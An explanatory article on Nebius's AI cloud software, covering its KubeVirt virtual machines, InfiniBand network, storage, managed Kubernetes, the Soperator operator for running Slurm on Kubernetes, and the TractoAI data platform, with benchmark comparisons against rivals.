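# Nebius's AI cloud software: managed Kubernetes, Soperator and TractoAI

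## The virtual machines, network, storage and managed Kubernetes underneath

Nebius Group is an Amsterdam-based neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. It also writes the software customers use to reach those GPUs. The lower layers are virtual machines, a network, storage and managed Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts, restarts and scales programs packed in containers across many machines. Soperator, which runs the supercomputing scheduler Slurm, and TractoAI, a data-processing platform, sit above these layers. Rival neoclouds rent out the same Nvidia chips, so apart from price, Nebius has to distinguish itself largely through its software.

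The basic unit of the business is the node, which is a server or a virtual machine standing in for one, usually with eight GPUs. A cluster is many nodes on a fast network, working on one job. Large training jobs need clusters for memory and speed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the common way of training keeps about 16 bytes for each (the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages), or about 6.5 terabytes in total. Eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs have 1.1 terabytes of memory altogether. More nodes also shorten training by processing more data at once. At every step, each GPU computes corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and all the GPUs combine their corrections before starting the next step, so one slow node or link delays the whole cluster.

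A customer can rent nodes as bare metal, meaning physical servers without virtual machines, but this leaves the customer a lot to install and maintain. Microsoft's documentation for its own Kubernetes service lists a GPU driver, a plugin through which Kubernetes finds the GPUs, and an exporter that reports GPU metrics. With these, Kubernetes can use the GPUs, but a training team also needs drivers for the cluster network, storage that every node can read, a scheduler, and someone to replace broken machines.

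Until 2024, Nebius was the parent company of Yandex, the Russian search and technology group. It completed the sale of its Russian businesses in July 2024 and kept engineers who had helped build Yandex's cloud. Founder and chief executive Arkady Volozh calls that month "the real starting point for Nebius" in the company's *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator. Nvidia, its main chip supplier, was among the investors who put in $700 million in December 2024. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Nebius*, a hands-on review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, trace the company's preference for virtual machines to the Yandex years.

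### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) is a computer imitated in software. A program on the physical server, called the hypervisor, gives the VM processor cores and memory and makes them look like a separate machine. Clouds usually use VMs to divide one server among several customers. Nebius uses them even when one customer takes all eight GPUs of a server, so it must have other reasons.

Nebius runs its VMs with KubeVirt, an open-source extension that lets Kubernetes manage VMs alongside containers. KubeVirt wraps each VM in a Pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, which consists of one or more containers placed together on a node. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nebius runs Kubernetes clusters that manage other Kubernetes clusters. The lower cluster spans the physical servers, and only Nebius can access it. When a customer asks for a GPU node, the lower cluster finds a server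 with room and starts a VM there. The VM joins the upper cluster, which belongs to the customer, where it looks like any other node and runs the customer's Pods. The reviewers note that Google Cloud organizes its computing in a similar way.

CoreWeave, Nebius's most direct competitor, starts from bare metal and sells long reservations. Nebius instead uses VMs. It can create and delete a VM quickly, attach a network disk to it, or start a replacement on a spare server, which makes it practical to sell GPUs by the hour to short-term customers. Nanos and colleagues therefore recommend Nebius for experiments and for inference (running a finished model) with fluctuating demand.

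The layer also gives customers less control. Engineers who tune performance like to read the processor's hardware counters, which record clock cycles, cache misses and wrongly predicted branches. Under KubeVirt, these counters have to be switched on in the VM's definition, which is stored in the cluster that only Nebius can access, so customers presumably have to ask Nebius to do it. Very large customers can get bare metal if they insist on it and sign a long rental.

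### The network, and whether virtual machines cost speed

InfiniBand is the high-speed network that carries data between GPUs in different nodes. *InfiniBand™ networking for Compute virtual machines with GPUs* describes a 400-gigabit-per-second connection for each GPU through a network card, or 3.2 terabits per second for an eight-GPU node. GPUDirect RDMA moves data directly between the GPU and its card, bypassing the CPU. In December 2025, Nebius announced 800-gigabit InfiniBand for the newer GB300 systems.

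The switches form a tree, with leaf switches nearest the servers, core switches above them and a root switch at the top. Nebius shows customers each VM's position in the tree so that a scheduler can place the nodes of one job close together. Nebius reports gains of up to 20%, depending on cluster size, in GPU communication tests that used this information.

A VM slows a program down mainly where the hypervisor has to mediate between the program and a device. Nebius avoids this for GPUs and InfiniBand cards by giving the VM direct control of the whole device, which is called passthrough. The driver inside the VM then operates the card as it would on a physical server. Nebius claims "zero performance degradation" as a result. The processor cores are still virtual, so a job that uses them heavily, for instance to prepare data, could lose some performance. Some KubeVirt users pin virtual cores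 to specific physical ones to keep response times steady.

When Nanos and colleagues raised the common view that bare metal is faster than virtual machines, Nebius told them to benchmark its platform. On their test cluster, they ran nccl-tests, which times data exchange among GPUs, and training jobs in torchtitan, a PyTorch library. Both performed as expected without tuning. The reviewers write that their initial testing "seems to validate" Nebius's claim. Their caution is justified because they give no figures and describe no matching run on bare metal.

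Nebius has submitted results to MLPerf, the benchmark suite of the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the tests on their own systems, which their engineers tune, and MLCommons verifies the results. In the Inference v5.1 round of September 2025, Nebius served Llama 3.1 405B from one host with four GB200 GPUs at 856 tokens per second when all requests were available at the start, and 596 when they arrived over time. These were the round's best GB200 results for that model, and were 6.7% and 14.2% above the best results of the previous round.

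They are weak evidence about the network, however, because Nebius ran all its v5.1 tests on single hosts. No data crossed the InfiniBand cards, so a cluster with a badly configured network would have scored the same. Inference scores also depend heavily on the serving software. NVIDIA credits Nebius with raising DeepSeek-R1 throughput on GB300 systems to 2.7 times its level six months earlier, on the same hardware. Changes that large would hide a loss of a few percent to virtualization.

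The Inference v6.0 round of spring 2026 did include a multi-node system, a full GB300 NVL72 rack with 72 GPUs in 18 nodes. In *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*, Nebius counts 10 first places in 16 contested results. On DeepSeek R1, the rack delivered 575,580 tokens per second against 64,510 for eight GPUs, or 99% of perfect scaling. This doesn't show how well training would scale, because training makes every GPU wait for all the others, while inference requests can go to separate copies of a model that hardly need to communicate.

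Training results are therefore the better test. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of the participants' own statements, covers a bare-metal GB300 rack from the neocloud Lambda that closely matches a Nebius rack in the same round. CoreWeave trained two of the same models on eight nodes with older B200 GPUs. The table compares these results with the times in Nebius' *MLPerf® Training 6.0*. The second Lambda time comes from Lambda itself.

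| Training run, June 2026 | Nebius (virtual machines) | Other provider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 72 GB300 GPUs | 11.87 min | 11.59 min (Lambda) |
| GPT-OSS 20B, 72 GB300 GPUs | 18.20 min | 18.35 min (Lambda) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 GPUs in eight nodes | 14.42 min (B300) | 16.54 min (CoreWeave, B200) |
| GPT-OSS 20B, 64 GPUs in eight nodes | 23.48 min (B300) | 26.98 min (CoreWeave, B200) |

On the racks, Nebius was 2.4% slower than Lambda on one model and 0.8% faster on the other. Training times for language models vary by very roughly 5% either way even after averaging, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, so neither gap is meaningful. The 72 GPUs in a rack communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, which is far faster than InfiniBand, so the rack results are weak evidence about the passed-through InfiniBand cards.

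The eight-node runs do use the cluster network, since NVLink in those systems only connects GPUs within the same server. Nebius had the newer chip, so the raw times don't show whether its VMs slow network traffic. The speed-up from one node to eight is more useful. For GPT-OSS 20B, Nebius went from 83.62 minutes to 23.48, a factor of 3.56. On B200s, Lambda's one-node time of 96.46 minutes and CoreWeave's eight-node time give a factor of 3.58. This is only a rough check because it combines results from two companies, but if Nebius's VMs seriously slowed network traffic, its speed-up should have been well below 3.58.

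Nebius's largest reported runs are older. In 2025 Nebius trained Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target in 244.6 minutes on 512 H200 GPUs and in 124.5 minutes on 1,024. Both runs used InfiniBand and Soperator. Doubling the cluster made training 1.97 times faster, which suggests that the network performs well at 128 nodes, although the ratio would be the same if every VM ran 3% slower. CoreWeave reported a run on 8,192 GPUs in the June 2026 round.

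Up to about a thousand GPUs, the public results show no sign of a meaningful performance loss from virtualization. Beyond that, only Nebius's own statements support the claim. Nebius has also softened its wording, telling MLCommons that its virtualized environment performs "close to bare-metal". ScitiX, another GPU cloud, makes almost the same claim a few pages later, so near-parity may be common among competent providers.

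### Storage

Nebius offers block disks, a shared filesystem and object storage. According to Nanos and colleagues, all three are built on YDB, an open-source distributed database that originated at Yandex. Nebius can therefore change its own storage system without waiting for a supplier.

A block disk looks to a VM like an ordinary drive. The standard network disk attaches to one running VM at a time and survives two simultaneous hardware failures. Its speed grows with its size, up to a maximum that Nebius lists as 450 MiB per second and 20,000 operations per second, which requires 960 GiB. Of the two faster types, one keeps three copies of the data and the other keeps only one. Nebius suggests the single-copy type for Kubernetes nodes, whose contents are mostly disposable. Some servers also have local SSDs, which are fast but unencrypted and lose their data when the VM stops.

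For training, the shared filesystem matters more. Many VMs can attach it at once and see the same folders, so they need only one copy of the code, data and checkpoints (saved states from which a training run can restart). Each VM mounts it through virtio-fs, which presents a file tree from outside the VM as if it were local. In their test cluster, Nanos and colleagues found a 197 TB filesystem mounted as the root directory, although no server needed that much storage of its own. Mounting the shared filesystem this way also lets Slurm users see the same root directory on every node.

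The same reviewers credit Nebius's storage with cutting the start-up time of new machines from over 10 minutes to around 2–3 minutes in some autoscaling examples. Most of that time is spent loading a container image or a model file. The reviewers do not give the file sizes or the number of machines, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

Nebius reports tested speeds of up to 15 GiB per second for reading and 10 for writing from a single client, and up to 1.9 and 1.5 TiB per second for a whole filesystem. Speed again rises with size, and every 4 TiB adds up to 3.70 GiB per second of reading. For 128 nodes to read at full speed together, a customer would need at least 2 PiB, which cost about $170,000 a month at the list price of July 2025. The customer may need more than that, because Nebius measured its 1.9 TiB per second on a filesystem of 20 PiB, where the listed rate would predict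 nearly ten times as much. Nebius does not explain the difference, but perhaps too few machines were reading to load the filesystem fully. In *Storage for AI workloads*, Nebius cites a customer's training run with 254 GPU hosts and 254 CPU hosts that reached over 500 GB per second in bursts.

Each VM caches file names and attributes for up to 15 seconds, so after one node deletes a file, it may still appear on another for a short time. A node is guaranteed to read new contents only if it opens the file after the writer has closed or flushed it. Code that uses files to pass signals between nodes has to allow for this.

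Object storage keeps files in buckets that programs reach over the network through Amazon's S3 interface. It suits very large datasets and finished checkpoints. Nebius advertises write speeds of up to 2 GiB per second per GPU for its faster class, called Enhanced. In the MLPerf Storage round of September 2026, a test that imitates the reading pattern of GPUs without using any, this class kept 768 simulated B200s busy at 102.83 GiB per second, more simulated GPUs than any other participant. Nebius also reports, in *MLPerf® Storage v3.0 results*, that eight machines wrote checkpoints at a combined 19.46 GiB per second, or about 2.4 each. At the advertised rate, an eight-GPU node would write at 16 GiB per second, but the test machines were CPU-only VMs on Ethernet, so the result neither confirms nor disproves the advertised speed. Customers can also use storage from WEKA, a Nebius partner.

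### Managed Kubernetes

In the managed service, Nebius maintains Kubernetes itself, especially the control plane, which keeps track of what should run and decides on which node. Nebius also supplies ready-made system images for the nodes. The customer decides what nodes to have and what to run on them.

Customers add GPUs to a Kubernetes cluster in node groups, which are sets of identical VMs. According to Nebius's *Working with GPUs in the Managed Service for Kubernetes®*, the customer picks a GPU type, a size (for example, eight H100s with 128 virtual cores and 1,600 GB of memory) and a driver version. For training across nodes, the customer also specifies a GPU cluster, which connects the group to an InfiniBand network. Every node boots from a disk image that already includes Nvidia's driver and the other GPU components, so the customer doesn't have to do the sort of installation work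 on Microsoft's list.

GPU type, size and GPU cluster are fixed for the life of a node group, so a customer who wants to change them has to create a new group and move the work over. The customer can change the driver version, but Nebius then recreates every node in the group. To split each GPU into several smaller ones, the customer has to forgo the ready-made driver setup and install Nvidia's GPU Operator. (An operator is a program inside Kubernetes that keeps a complex system in the state its owner has declared.) If the nodes use InfiniBand or B200 GPUs, the customer also has to install Nvidia's Network Operator. The ready-made setup is convenient and not unusual. Microsoft offers a preview of GPU nodes with the driver, plugin and metrics exporter already installed.

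A node group has either a fixed number of nodes or a minimum and a maximum between which the cluster autoscaler adjusts it. The autoscaler adds a node when no existing node has enough free resources for a Pod, and removes nodes that are mostly idle. Nebius warns of two problems that can leave expensive GPU nodes running unnecessarily. The first is that small Kubernetes programs for name lookup and networking keep a GPU node running if they can't run elsewhere, so Nebius advises adding at least two cheap CPU nodes. The second is a bug in the open-source autoscaler that can start more GPU nodes than the work requires when the customer has installed both Nvidia operators. Nebius's remedy is to remove the operators and move to a node group with the ready-made image.

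Customers can also choose whether a node group uses reserved capacity or the common pool, and whether its nodes are preemptible. Preemptible nodes cost less, but Nebius may take them back while work is running, much like spot instances on the large clouds. Nanos and colleagues say Nebius offers them mainly to inference customers. They suit inference because a service with many copies of a model can lose one and send requests to the rest. A training job that spans many nodes stops when it loses one, and all progress since the last checkpoint is lost.

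In 2026, Nebius added support for using SkyPilot, an open-source tool that finds machines for AI jobs, with the Kubernetes autoscaler. SkyPilot can now work through the autoscaler to search Nebius's regions for free GPUs and start a node group from zero nodes when it finds some.

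## Soperator: running Slurm inside Kubernetes

Kubernetes keeps programs running, but many research teams prefer to allocate GPUs with Slurm, an open-source scheduler that queues jobs and assigns them to nodes. Nebius wrote Soperator to run Slurm on top of Kubernetes. It released Soperator as open source in September 2024 and also offers it as a managed service.

### Why AI teams want both

Slurm dates from 2002 and schedules jobs on over 65% of the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, according to NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm*. To run a job, a user writes a shell script that states how many nodes and GPUs it needs, and submits it with `sbatch`. The job waits in a queue until Slurm can give it all its nodes at once. Training needs this, because a 16-node job that held only 15 nodes would leave 120 GPUs idle until the last node came free. While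 a big job waits, Slurm can run short jobs in the gaps. An organization can also give each team a share of the cluster, and a team that has recently used more than its share moves down the queue.

Kubernetes restarts and scales programs automatically, so it suits services that should run indefinitely, such as websites or inference. It is less suited to training because, according to a comparison by SkyPilot, it needs extensions to start all the Pods of a job together. In the same comparison, SkyPilot describes Slurm as awkward for serving models and its clusters as static.

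Running Slurm inside Kubernetes lets a company train and serve models on the same cluster. If it kept two clusters, neither could use the other's idle GPUs, and its engineers would have to maintain two sets of tools for monitoring and repair. Researchers with years of Slurm scripts rarely want to rewrite them, and with this setup they can keep using sbatch while Kubernetes starts, repairs and updates the nodes.

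### What the operator does

Soperator is a Kubernetes operator that keeps a Slurm cluster in the state its owner has declared. Kubernetes has built-in types for simple things like Pods and disks but none for a Slurm cluster, so installing Soperator adds one, called SlurmCluster. In this resource, the customer specifies the number of login and worker nodes, the storage they use and how Slurm should behave.

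The operator runs in its own Pod and repeats a loop called reconciliation. It reads the SlurmCluster resource, compares it with what exists and corrects any difference. If the customer raises the number of workers from 12 to 16, the operator requests four more worker Pods.

Every Slurm node is a Pod, according to Nebius's *Soperator cluster architecture*. Users connect over SSH to a login node, which the system picks at random to spread the load. Controller nodes keep the queue and decide which job runs where. Worker nodes do the computing, and a Slurm program called slurmd on each one starts and stops a job's processes. In Nebius's cloud, a worker Pod runs on one of the virtual machines described earlier.

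This setup has two schedulers. Kubernetes assigns each worker Pod to a machine, and Slurm assigns jobs to those Pods. SchedMD (2025), which develops Slurm, describes the same division in its own operator, where Kubernetes does not schedule jobs. Queues and priorities therefore work as they do on an ordinary Slurm cluster.

Kubernetes restarts the controller when it detects a crash, and the controller's saved state is on a persistent disk. However, in a design proposal on GitHub, Nebius engineers wrote that their existing probe of the controller missed some failures, and they planned a fuller one.

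### The shared root filesystem

On a conventional Slurm cluster, each node has its own system disk, and administrators have to keep the disks identical. If one of the 16 nodes running a job has an outdated library, the whole job can fail. Soperator instead gives every login and worker node the same root directory, the top folder in Linux, by mounting the shared filesystem described above. The nodes therefore share programs, libraries and user accounts as well as data, and a change on one node appears on all of them.

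Linux isn't designed for several machines to share a root filesystem, so some directories stay local to each node. Nebius' *Architecture*, a design document from early 2025, lists /dev (hardware devices), /proc (running processes), /tmp (temporary files, which Soperator keeps in memory) and /run, among others. Device drivers and some low-level libraries come from each node's container image and appear at their usual paths in the shared tree.

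A worker therefore has two environments. The outer one is the Pod's container, where slurmd runs, and the inner one is the shared filesystem, which Nebius calls the jail. When a job arrives, slurmd creates a process for it. Before that process runs the user's command, a short plugin written by Nebius gives it a separate set of mounted disks and calls pivot_root, a Linux function that changes the process's root directory. From then on, "/" means the shared disk, and the job can't reach the outer container's own files. Docker isolates its containers in a similar but more complex way. Soperator uses an existing OpenSSH setting to place SSH sessions on login nodes in the jail.

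### One job, from installation to repair

Suppose a cluster has 16 workers with eight GPUs each. A user logs in and installs a Python library with pip. The files go to the shared disk, so every worker has the library. The user then submits a training script to run on all 16 workers. Once they are all free, the controller starts the job, and slurmd on each worker launches eight processes, one per GPU. The plugin moves them into the jail, where they load the library and begin training. Every hour the script saves a checkpoint to the shared disk.

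During the night, a GPU on one worker fails, and the whole run stops with an error. Soperator can't rescue the run, but it can keep the next job away from the faulty GPU. Nebius' *Health management of worker nodes in Soperator clusters* describes the procedure. When a node fails a critical check, Soperator drains it, so running jobs may finish but no new ones start. It then puts the node in a "suspicious reservation" and runs more extensive tests, including hardware-level ones. If the node passes, it returns to service. If it fails, Soperator marks it as unhealthy in Kubernetes, which triggers its automatic re-creation. The new worker mounts the shared root, so it has the user's library as soon as it joins, without manual setup.

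The job still has to start again. Slurm can put it back in the queue, but the user's script must load the last checkpoint. SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11* describe a new "expedited requeue" mode that gives such a job the highest priority and keeps its previous nodes free of other work. It applies when a node fails, or when the script ends with an error and a check after the job also fails. A dead GPU often leaves the rest of the node running, so in this example the expedited restart would probably depend on that check.

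### Health checks in 2026

Soperator checks for bad nodes in several ways. According to Nebius' *Combining Slurm and Kubernetes by using Soperator*, quick checks look for critical hardware and software problems, and scripts test the GPUs before and after each job. In early 2025 the quick checks took up to 10 seconds and could run alongside a user's work. Longer checks run as ordinary Slurm jobs. One of them times all-reduce, the operation in which GPUs combine their results, and drains nodes that are slower than a set speed. Others stress the GPUs, run Nvidia's diagnostics or measure memory bandwidth.

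Nebius's cloud also monitors the underlying hardware. When it finds a fault, it issues a maintenance event for the virtual machine, and Soperator drains and re-creates the node. If the event arrives during the extensive tests, Soperator stops testing and replaces the node.

Slow GPUs are harder to deal with than dead ones, because they can delay the whole job without crashing it. The longer checks queue for the node like any other job, and draining a node lets its current job finish. A training run of several weeks could therefore continue at reduced speed until somebody stops it. Users can add their own tests before and after each step of a job, but Soperator doesn't replace nodes that fail them unless the customer asks Nebius to set that up.

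### What the design costs

Any change to the shared root, whether a fix or a mistake, reaches every node. If a user replaces PyTorch with a version that doesn't match the GPU driver, every node soon has the wrong version, including nodes running other people's jobs. Restarting the Pods doesn't help, because that resets only the outer containers, and the bad files are on the persistent disk. Reconciliation doesn't help either, because the SlurmCluster resource doesn't list the users' libraries. Users can guard against this by installing software in separate virtual environments or running jobs in containers that include their own libraries, which Soperator supports through Nvidia's Pyxis plugin.

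Nebius acknowledges that shared disks are also much slower than local ones. This matters most for work with many small files, such as installing Python packages, and less for reading datasets or writing checkpoints. In early 2025, a Nebius developer wrote that it was "not a big deal" if installations took two or three times longer, because users install software less often. Customers can mount faster storage at particular folders inside the jail. In 2026, Nebius added local SSDs to managed clusters for caches and scratch files.

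Soperator generates Slurm's configuration files from the SlurmCluster resource and rewrites them at every update, so hand edits are lost. This may surprise experienced Slurm administrators, who are used to editing the files in /etc/slurm or changing settings with the command scontrol. Soperator also removes partitions (groups of nodes with their own scheduling rules) created with scontrol. Draining a node by hand still works, because that changes the node's state, not the configuration. This approach prevents a cluster from accumulating forgotten edits, but customers can only make lasting changes that Soperator supports.

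Nebius' *Limitations*, a list from early Soperator releases, already included this restriction. Other items on the list no longer apply. Early clusters could have only GPU nodes and a single partition, but customers can now create workers without GPUs and several partitions, which may overlap.

Scaling down has improved less. In early versions, removed nodes stayed in the controller's memory until someone deleted them by hand. Nebius' *Ephemeral nodes in Soperator* describes the current solution, a feature that requires version 3.0 and that Nebius has to enable. Users can then release chosen workers with a Slurm command, when the workers are idle, after their current job, or immediately. Slurm powers the workers up again when a queued job needs them, so users who want them to stay off must also drain them.

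Without ephemeral nodes, shrinking a cluster usually involves Nebius's support staff and can interrupt jobs or bring down the whole cluster. This is hard to reconcile with Nebius's claim that a Soperator cluster "scales automatically to your current workload". Even with ephemeral nodes, the GPUs come from the customer's reserved capacity, so the main benefit of scaling down is freeing them for other work, such as inference.

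### Three versions and an outside test

Customers can install the open-source software themselves, create a cluster in Nebius's web console with Managed Soperator, or have Nebius's engineers build one under the Pro Solution, which is meant for large or unusual installations.

| | Open source | Managed | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Customer | Customer, in the console | Nebius's engineers with the customer |
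| Where it runs | Any Kubernetes cluster | Nebius | Nebius |
| Lasting changes to Slurm settings | Customer edits the SlurmCluster resource | Console and other Nebius interfaces | Support ticket |
| Automatic replacement of broken nodes | Only on Nebius's cloud | Yes | Yes |

Nebius's pages contradict each other on whether the open-source version of Soperator includes health checks. The product page, *Managed Soperator*, lists none, while the documentation says that all versions run the built-in checks. The documentation is probably right. The code for the checks is in the public repository, and the product page may be out of date, since its answers match a table in the mid-2025 launch post, *Introducing Managed Soperator*. The product page also calls the software "cloud agnostic", but according to Nebius's *Deploying Soperator clusters*, the company has not tested it on any other platform.

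At launch, the managed version allowed up to 32 GPUs, or four nodes, and listed health checks and automatic repair as "coming soon". According to Nebius's changelog, the service became generally available at the end of February 2026 and gained built-in checks and repair about two months later. In March 2026, Nebius limited GPU workers to customers with reserved capacity. Teams can therefore no longer get GPUs by the hour through Managed Soperator, although Nebius's virtual machines make hourly use practical.

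SemiAnalysis tried the managed version in the summer of 2025, as part of the roughly five-day tests of GPU clouds described in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). Their cluster came ready to use, with drivers, Docker and passwordless SSH between nodes already set up. Nanos and colleagues stress that this should not be taken for granted, since other providers had trouble installing Soperator or its rival Slinky with good default settings. Competitors can download Soperator from GitHub, so a good part of what Nebius offers here seems to be its experience in running the software.

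The reviewers were less impressed by the monitoring, which was at first a basic dashboard reached through an SSH tunnel, though later updates improved it considerably. Nebius was also slower than CoreWeave at downloading containers. A 22.1 GB PyTorch container took 45–60 seconds on clouds in Nebius's tier and under 10 seconds at CoreWeave, which keeps local copies. Many of the lowest-ranked clouds needed more than four minutes. As Nanos and colleagues admit, a test of this length can't measure reliability over time, and this one took place before Nebius completed the repair system.

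### Other ways to run Slurm on Kubernetes

Nebius (2024) announced Soperator as the "world's first fully featured" open-source Kubernetes operator for Slurm. CoreWeave had released SUNK (Slurm on Kubernetes) in October 2023, but SUNK is proprietary. The cloud company Vultr already had an open-source operator called SLiK, so Nebius's claim depends on what counts as fully featured. Soperator may well have done more than SLiK, but at release it had only a single partition and no support for LDAP, a common way of managing company user accounts. Many administrators would consider multiple partitions and LDAP support basic. Nebius called the release its "very first public version".

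The closest alternative today is Slinky, an open-source project by SchedMD, which is now part of NVIDIA. Slinky's operator also describes a Slurm cluster in Kubernetes resources and runs its parts as Pods. The main difference is that workers get their system software from container images and their configuration from Slurm over the network, rather than relying on a shared root. To update the software, an administrator rolls out a new image, and Slinky drains each worker before replacing it. This takes more effort than installing a package once on a shared disk, but a faulty image should show up on the first few nodes before it reaches the rest. A team can still mount shared folders for data.

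Slinky can also add and remove workers automatically. When a cluster shrinks, it drains workers before removing them, starting with those whose jobs will finish soonest. A second component, slurm-bridge, lets Slurm schedule ordinary Kubernetes Pods. NVIDIA reports running Slinky on clusters of over 8,000 GPUs, with communication between GPUs as fast as under Slurm without containers. Nebius's largest published benchmark run used 1,024 GPUs. NVIDIA's results for Slinky and Nebius's for Soperator are both self-reported.

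SUNK is the oldest of these systems, and in late 2025 SemiAnalysis considered it more mature than Soperator or Slinky. CoreWeave's *Why SUNK Redefines the AI Research Cluster for Production-Grade Training* (2026) quotes the firm's judgment that SUNK was the only viable way to run Slurm and Kubernetes jobs on one cluster. That judgment is becoming outdated, because Google Cloud's *About Slurm on GKE* describes an add-on for its managed Kubernetes that shares machines between Slurm and Kubernetes jobs, and Soperator can now hand whole nodes over to inference. CoreWeave has begun to offer SUNK outside its own data centers and quotes a customer who is deploying it on other providers' clusters.

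Slinky is probably the bigger challenge for Nebius, because it is free and backed by the company that makes the GPUs. A rival no longer needs to write its own operator to offer Slurm on Kubernetes. *Slurm on Crusoe Managed Kubernetes* (O'Connor, 2026) describes how Crusoe, another GPU cloud, built its managed Slurm service on Slinky.

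## TractoAI, YTsaurus and the serverless services

Soperator saves a team the work of installing Slurm, but the team still has to decide how many nodes to reserve, pay for them when they are idle, and write a job script for each run. A serverless service takes over most of this. The customer submits work, and the provider finds and manages the machines.

Serverless compute suits teams with irregular work. A team that reserves 128 GPUs and uses them for six hours a day pays for 18 idle hours. With serverless compute, it would pay only for the six hours it uses, though probably at a higher hourly rate, and would depend on the provider having enough free GPUs when it needs them. A training run of several weeks has few idle hours, so there is little to save. Nebius' *Train any model, at any scale* accordingly recommends serverless compute for early experiments and clusters for large runs.

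TractoAI, which dates from 2023, is Nebius's serverless platform for data processing and GPU jobs. Customers can submit a dataset and a function to apply to it, instead of writing a job script for known machines. This ability comes from YTsaurus, an open-source platform for storing and processing data. Yandex began developing YTsaurus around 2010 and released it under the Apache 2.0 license in March 2023.

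### How YTsaurus stores and processes data

YTsaurus keeps data in Cypress, a tree of folders that spans many servers. A path such as `//home/anna/problems` leads to a file or a table, so the user doesn't need to know which disks hold it. According to Nebius' *TractoAI is a modern way to tackle AI & Big Data challenges*, users can choose between hard disks and faster NVMe drives, and can save space on older data with erasure coding. This method stores extra pieces that the system can use to rebuild lost ones. With six pieces of data and three extra ones, for instance, a dataset takes up 1.5 times its original size and survives the loss of any three pieces. Three full copies would take up twice as much space and survive the loss of only two copies.

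Tables matter more than files. Nebius says a table can have trillions of rows and thousands of columns, with cells that hold numbers, text, images or video. An AI dataset might have one row per document. Because the system tracks where each row begins and ends, it can automatically divide a table among hundreds of machines, whereas the user's own code often has to divide up a folder of files.

YTsaurus processes tables with MapReduce, a method Google made famous in the 2000s. A map operation applies a function to each row independently, and a reduce operation groups rows that share a key and combines them. If you wanted to count the pages from each website in a web crawl, the map function would return the site's name for each page. The system would then send all rows with the same name to the same machine, where the reduce function would count them.

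A scheduler divides each operation into tasks and places them on machines with enough free processors, memory or GPUs. Many teams can share one cluster, so one team can use machines that another leaves idle. People who prefer not to write map functions can query the same tables with SQL through ClickHouse or process them with Apache Spark, both widely used open-source data tools.

The YTsaurus project says its platform scales to a million CPU cores, thousands of GPUs, tens of thousands of nodes and exabytes of data. Yandex Cloud, in *Yandex Managed Service for YTsaurus*, claims support for millions of CPUs in a single cluster. Both figures come from organizations that develop or sell the software, and they describe YTsaurus's capacity, not TractoAI's size. For TractoAI, Nebius reported workloads that processed petabytes of data on tens of thousands of CPUs and used thousands of H100 GPU-hours.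 That is a lot of data but little GPU time, since 128 GPUs use over 3,000 GPU-hours in a day.

### What TractoAI adds

Nebius has also offered YTsaurus more or less as it is through *Managed Service for YTsaurus*, a preview-stage service in which Nebius installs and updates a YTsaurus cluster for the customer. TractoAI hides the cluster, and its users work in notebooks, which are web pages for writing and running code in small blocks. They start from ready-made examples for common tasks. The YTsaurus layer is still easy to see because users connect through YTsaurus's own configuration file.

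Training doesn't fit the map pattern, because the GPUs have to exchange corrections at every step. TractoAI therefore has a separate tool for it, Tractorun, which supports PyTorch and JAX, another framework for training models. According to TractoAI, the user specifies the number of nodes and GPUs, and Tractorun starts and coordinates the processes. It gives each process the address of the main node, the total number of processes and the process's own number, or rank. PyTorch uses these values to connect the processes. On two eight-GPU nodes with one process per GPU, the ranks run from 0 to 15.

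Slurm supplies similar values, so coordination alone gives TractoAI little advantage over Soperator. The larger benefits are that the customer doesn't have to manage a Kubernetes cluster or InfiniBand drivers, and that the data can stay in one place. A team can clean a dataset with MapReduce, train on the resulting table and save its checkpoints in the same storage. Existing training code needs small changes. The user wraps it in a function and adds a call that sets up the environment.

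TractoAI also runs Ray, a popular open-source system for spreading Python programs over many machines, so a team that already uses Ray can try TractoAI without learning MapReduce. However, TractoAI's *Run ray on tracto.ai* lists Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models to users, as unsupported, and some Ray commands may not work properly.

Customers can pay per second or per workload, or reserve capacity at a discount. TractoAI advertises the same performance as most cloud providers at "up to 10x lower cost", and attributes this to running on Nebius's bare metal without the usual overhead. Removing virtual machines can't explain much of a tenfold difference, since they seem to reduce performance by a few percent at most. If some customers do save that much, the more likely reason is the other provider's prices or the hours they no longer pay for.

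Another claim is that users can scale to hundreds of GPUs in seconds. Since new machines on Nebius can take a few minutes to start, this is plausible only if the machines are already running and idle. Loading a large model onto them would take additional time.

### One map operation, with 650,000 math problems

SynthLabs, a startup that works on training methods for language models, used TractoAI while building Big-Math, a public collection of math problems for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem and earns a reward if its answer matches the recorded one, so a wrong recorded answer rewards the wrong behavior. To check the data, SynthLabs had a language model answer all of the nearly 650,000 problems in the original dataset, according to Nebius' customer story *SynthLabs*.

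A job like this starts with a table that has one row per problem, containing the question and the recorded answer. In a notebook, an engineer writes a function that handles a single row by sending the question to the model and returning the reply. The engineer then names an input table and an output table. YT Framework's *Map Operations*, a guide to a third-party tool for YTsaurus, also describes a development mode that runs the tasks one after another, so engineers can find mistakes cheaply before paying for hundreds of GPUs.

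When the operation starts, YTsaurus splits the input table into tasks. With 1,000 rows per task, there would be about 650, and the scheduler would start as many as it had room for. Each task applies the function to its rows, and the replies go into the output table. If a machine fails, the scheduler can give its rows to another machine while the remaining tasks continue, whereas a training job would stop.

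Loading a separate copy of the model for every task would be wasteful, so the tasks send their questions to inference servers, programs that keep a model in GPU memory and answer requests. TractoAI adds servers as the load grows. If one server answered ten problems a second, it would need about 18 hours for the whole dataset, while 20 would finish in under an hour with no change to the engineer's function.

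The output table can then show the model's answer beside the recorded one. A match is good evidence that the recorded answer is right, but a mismatch may be the model's mistake.

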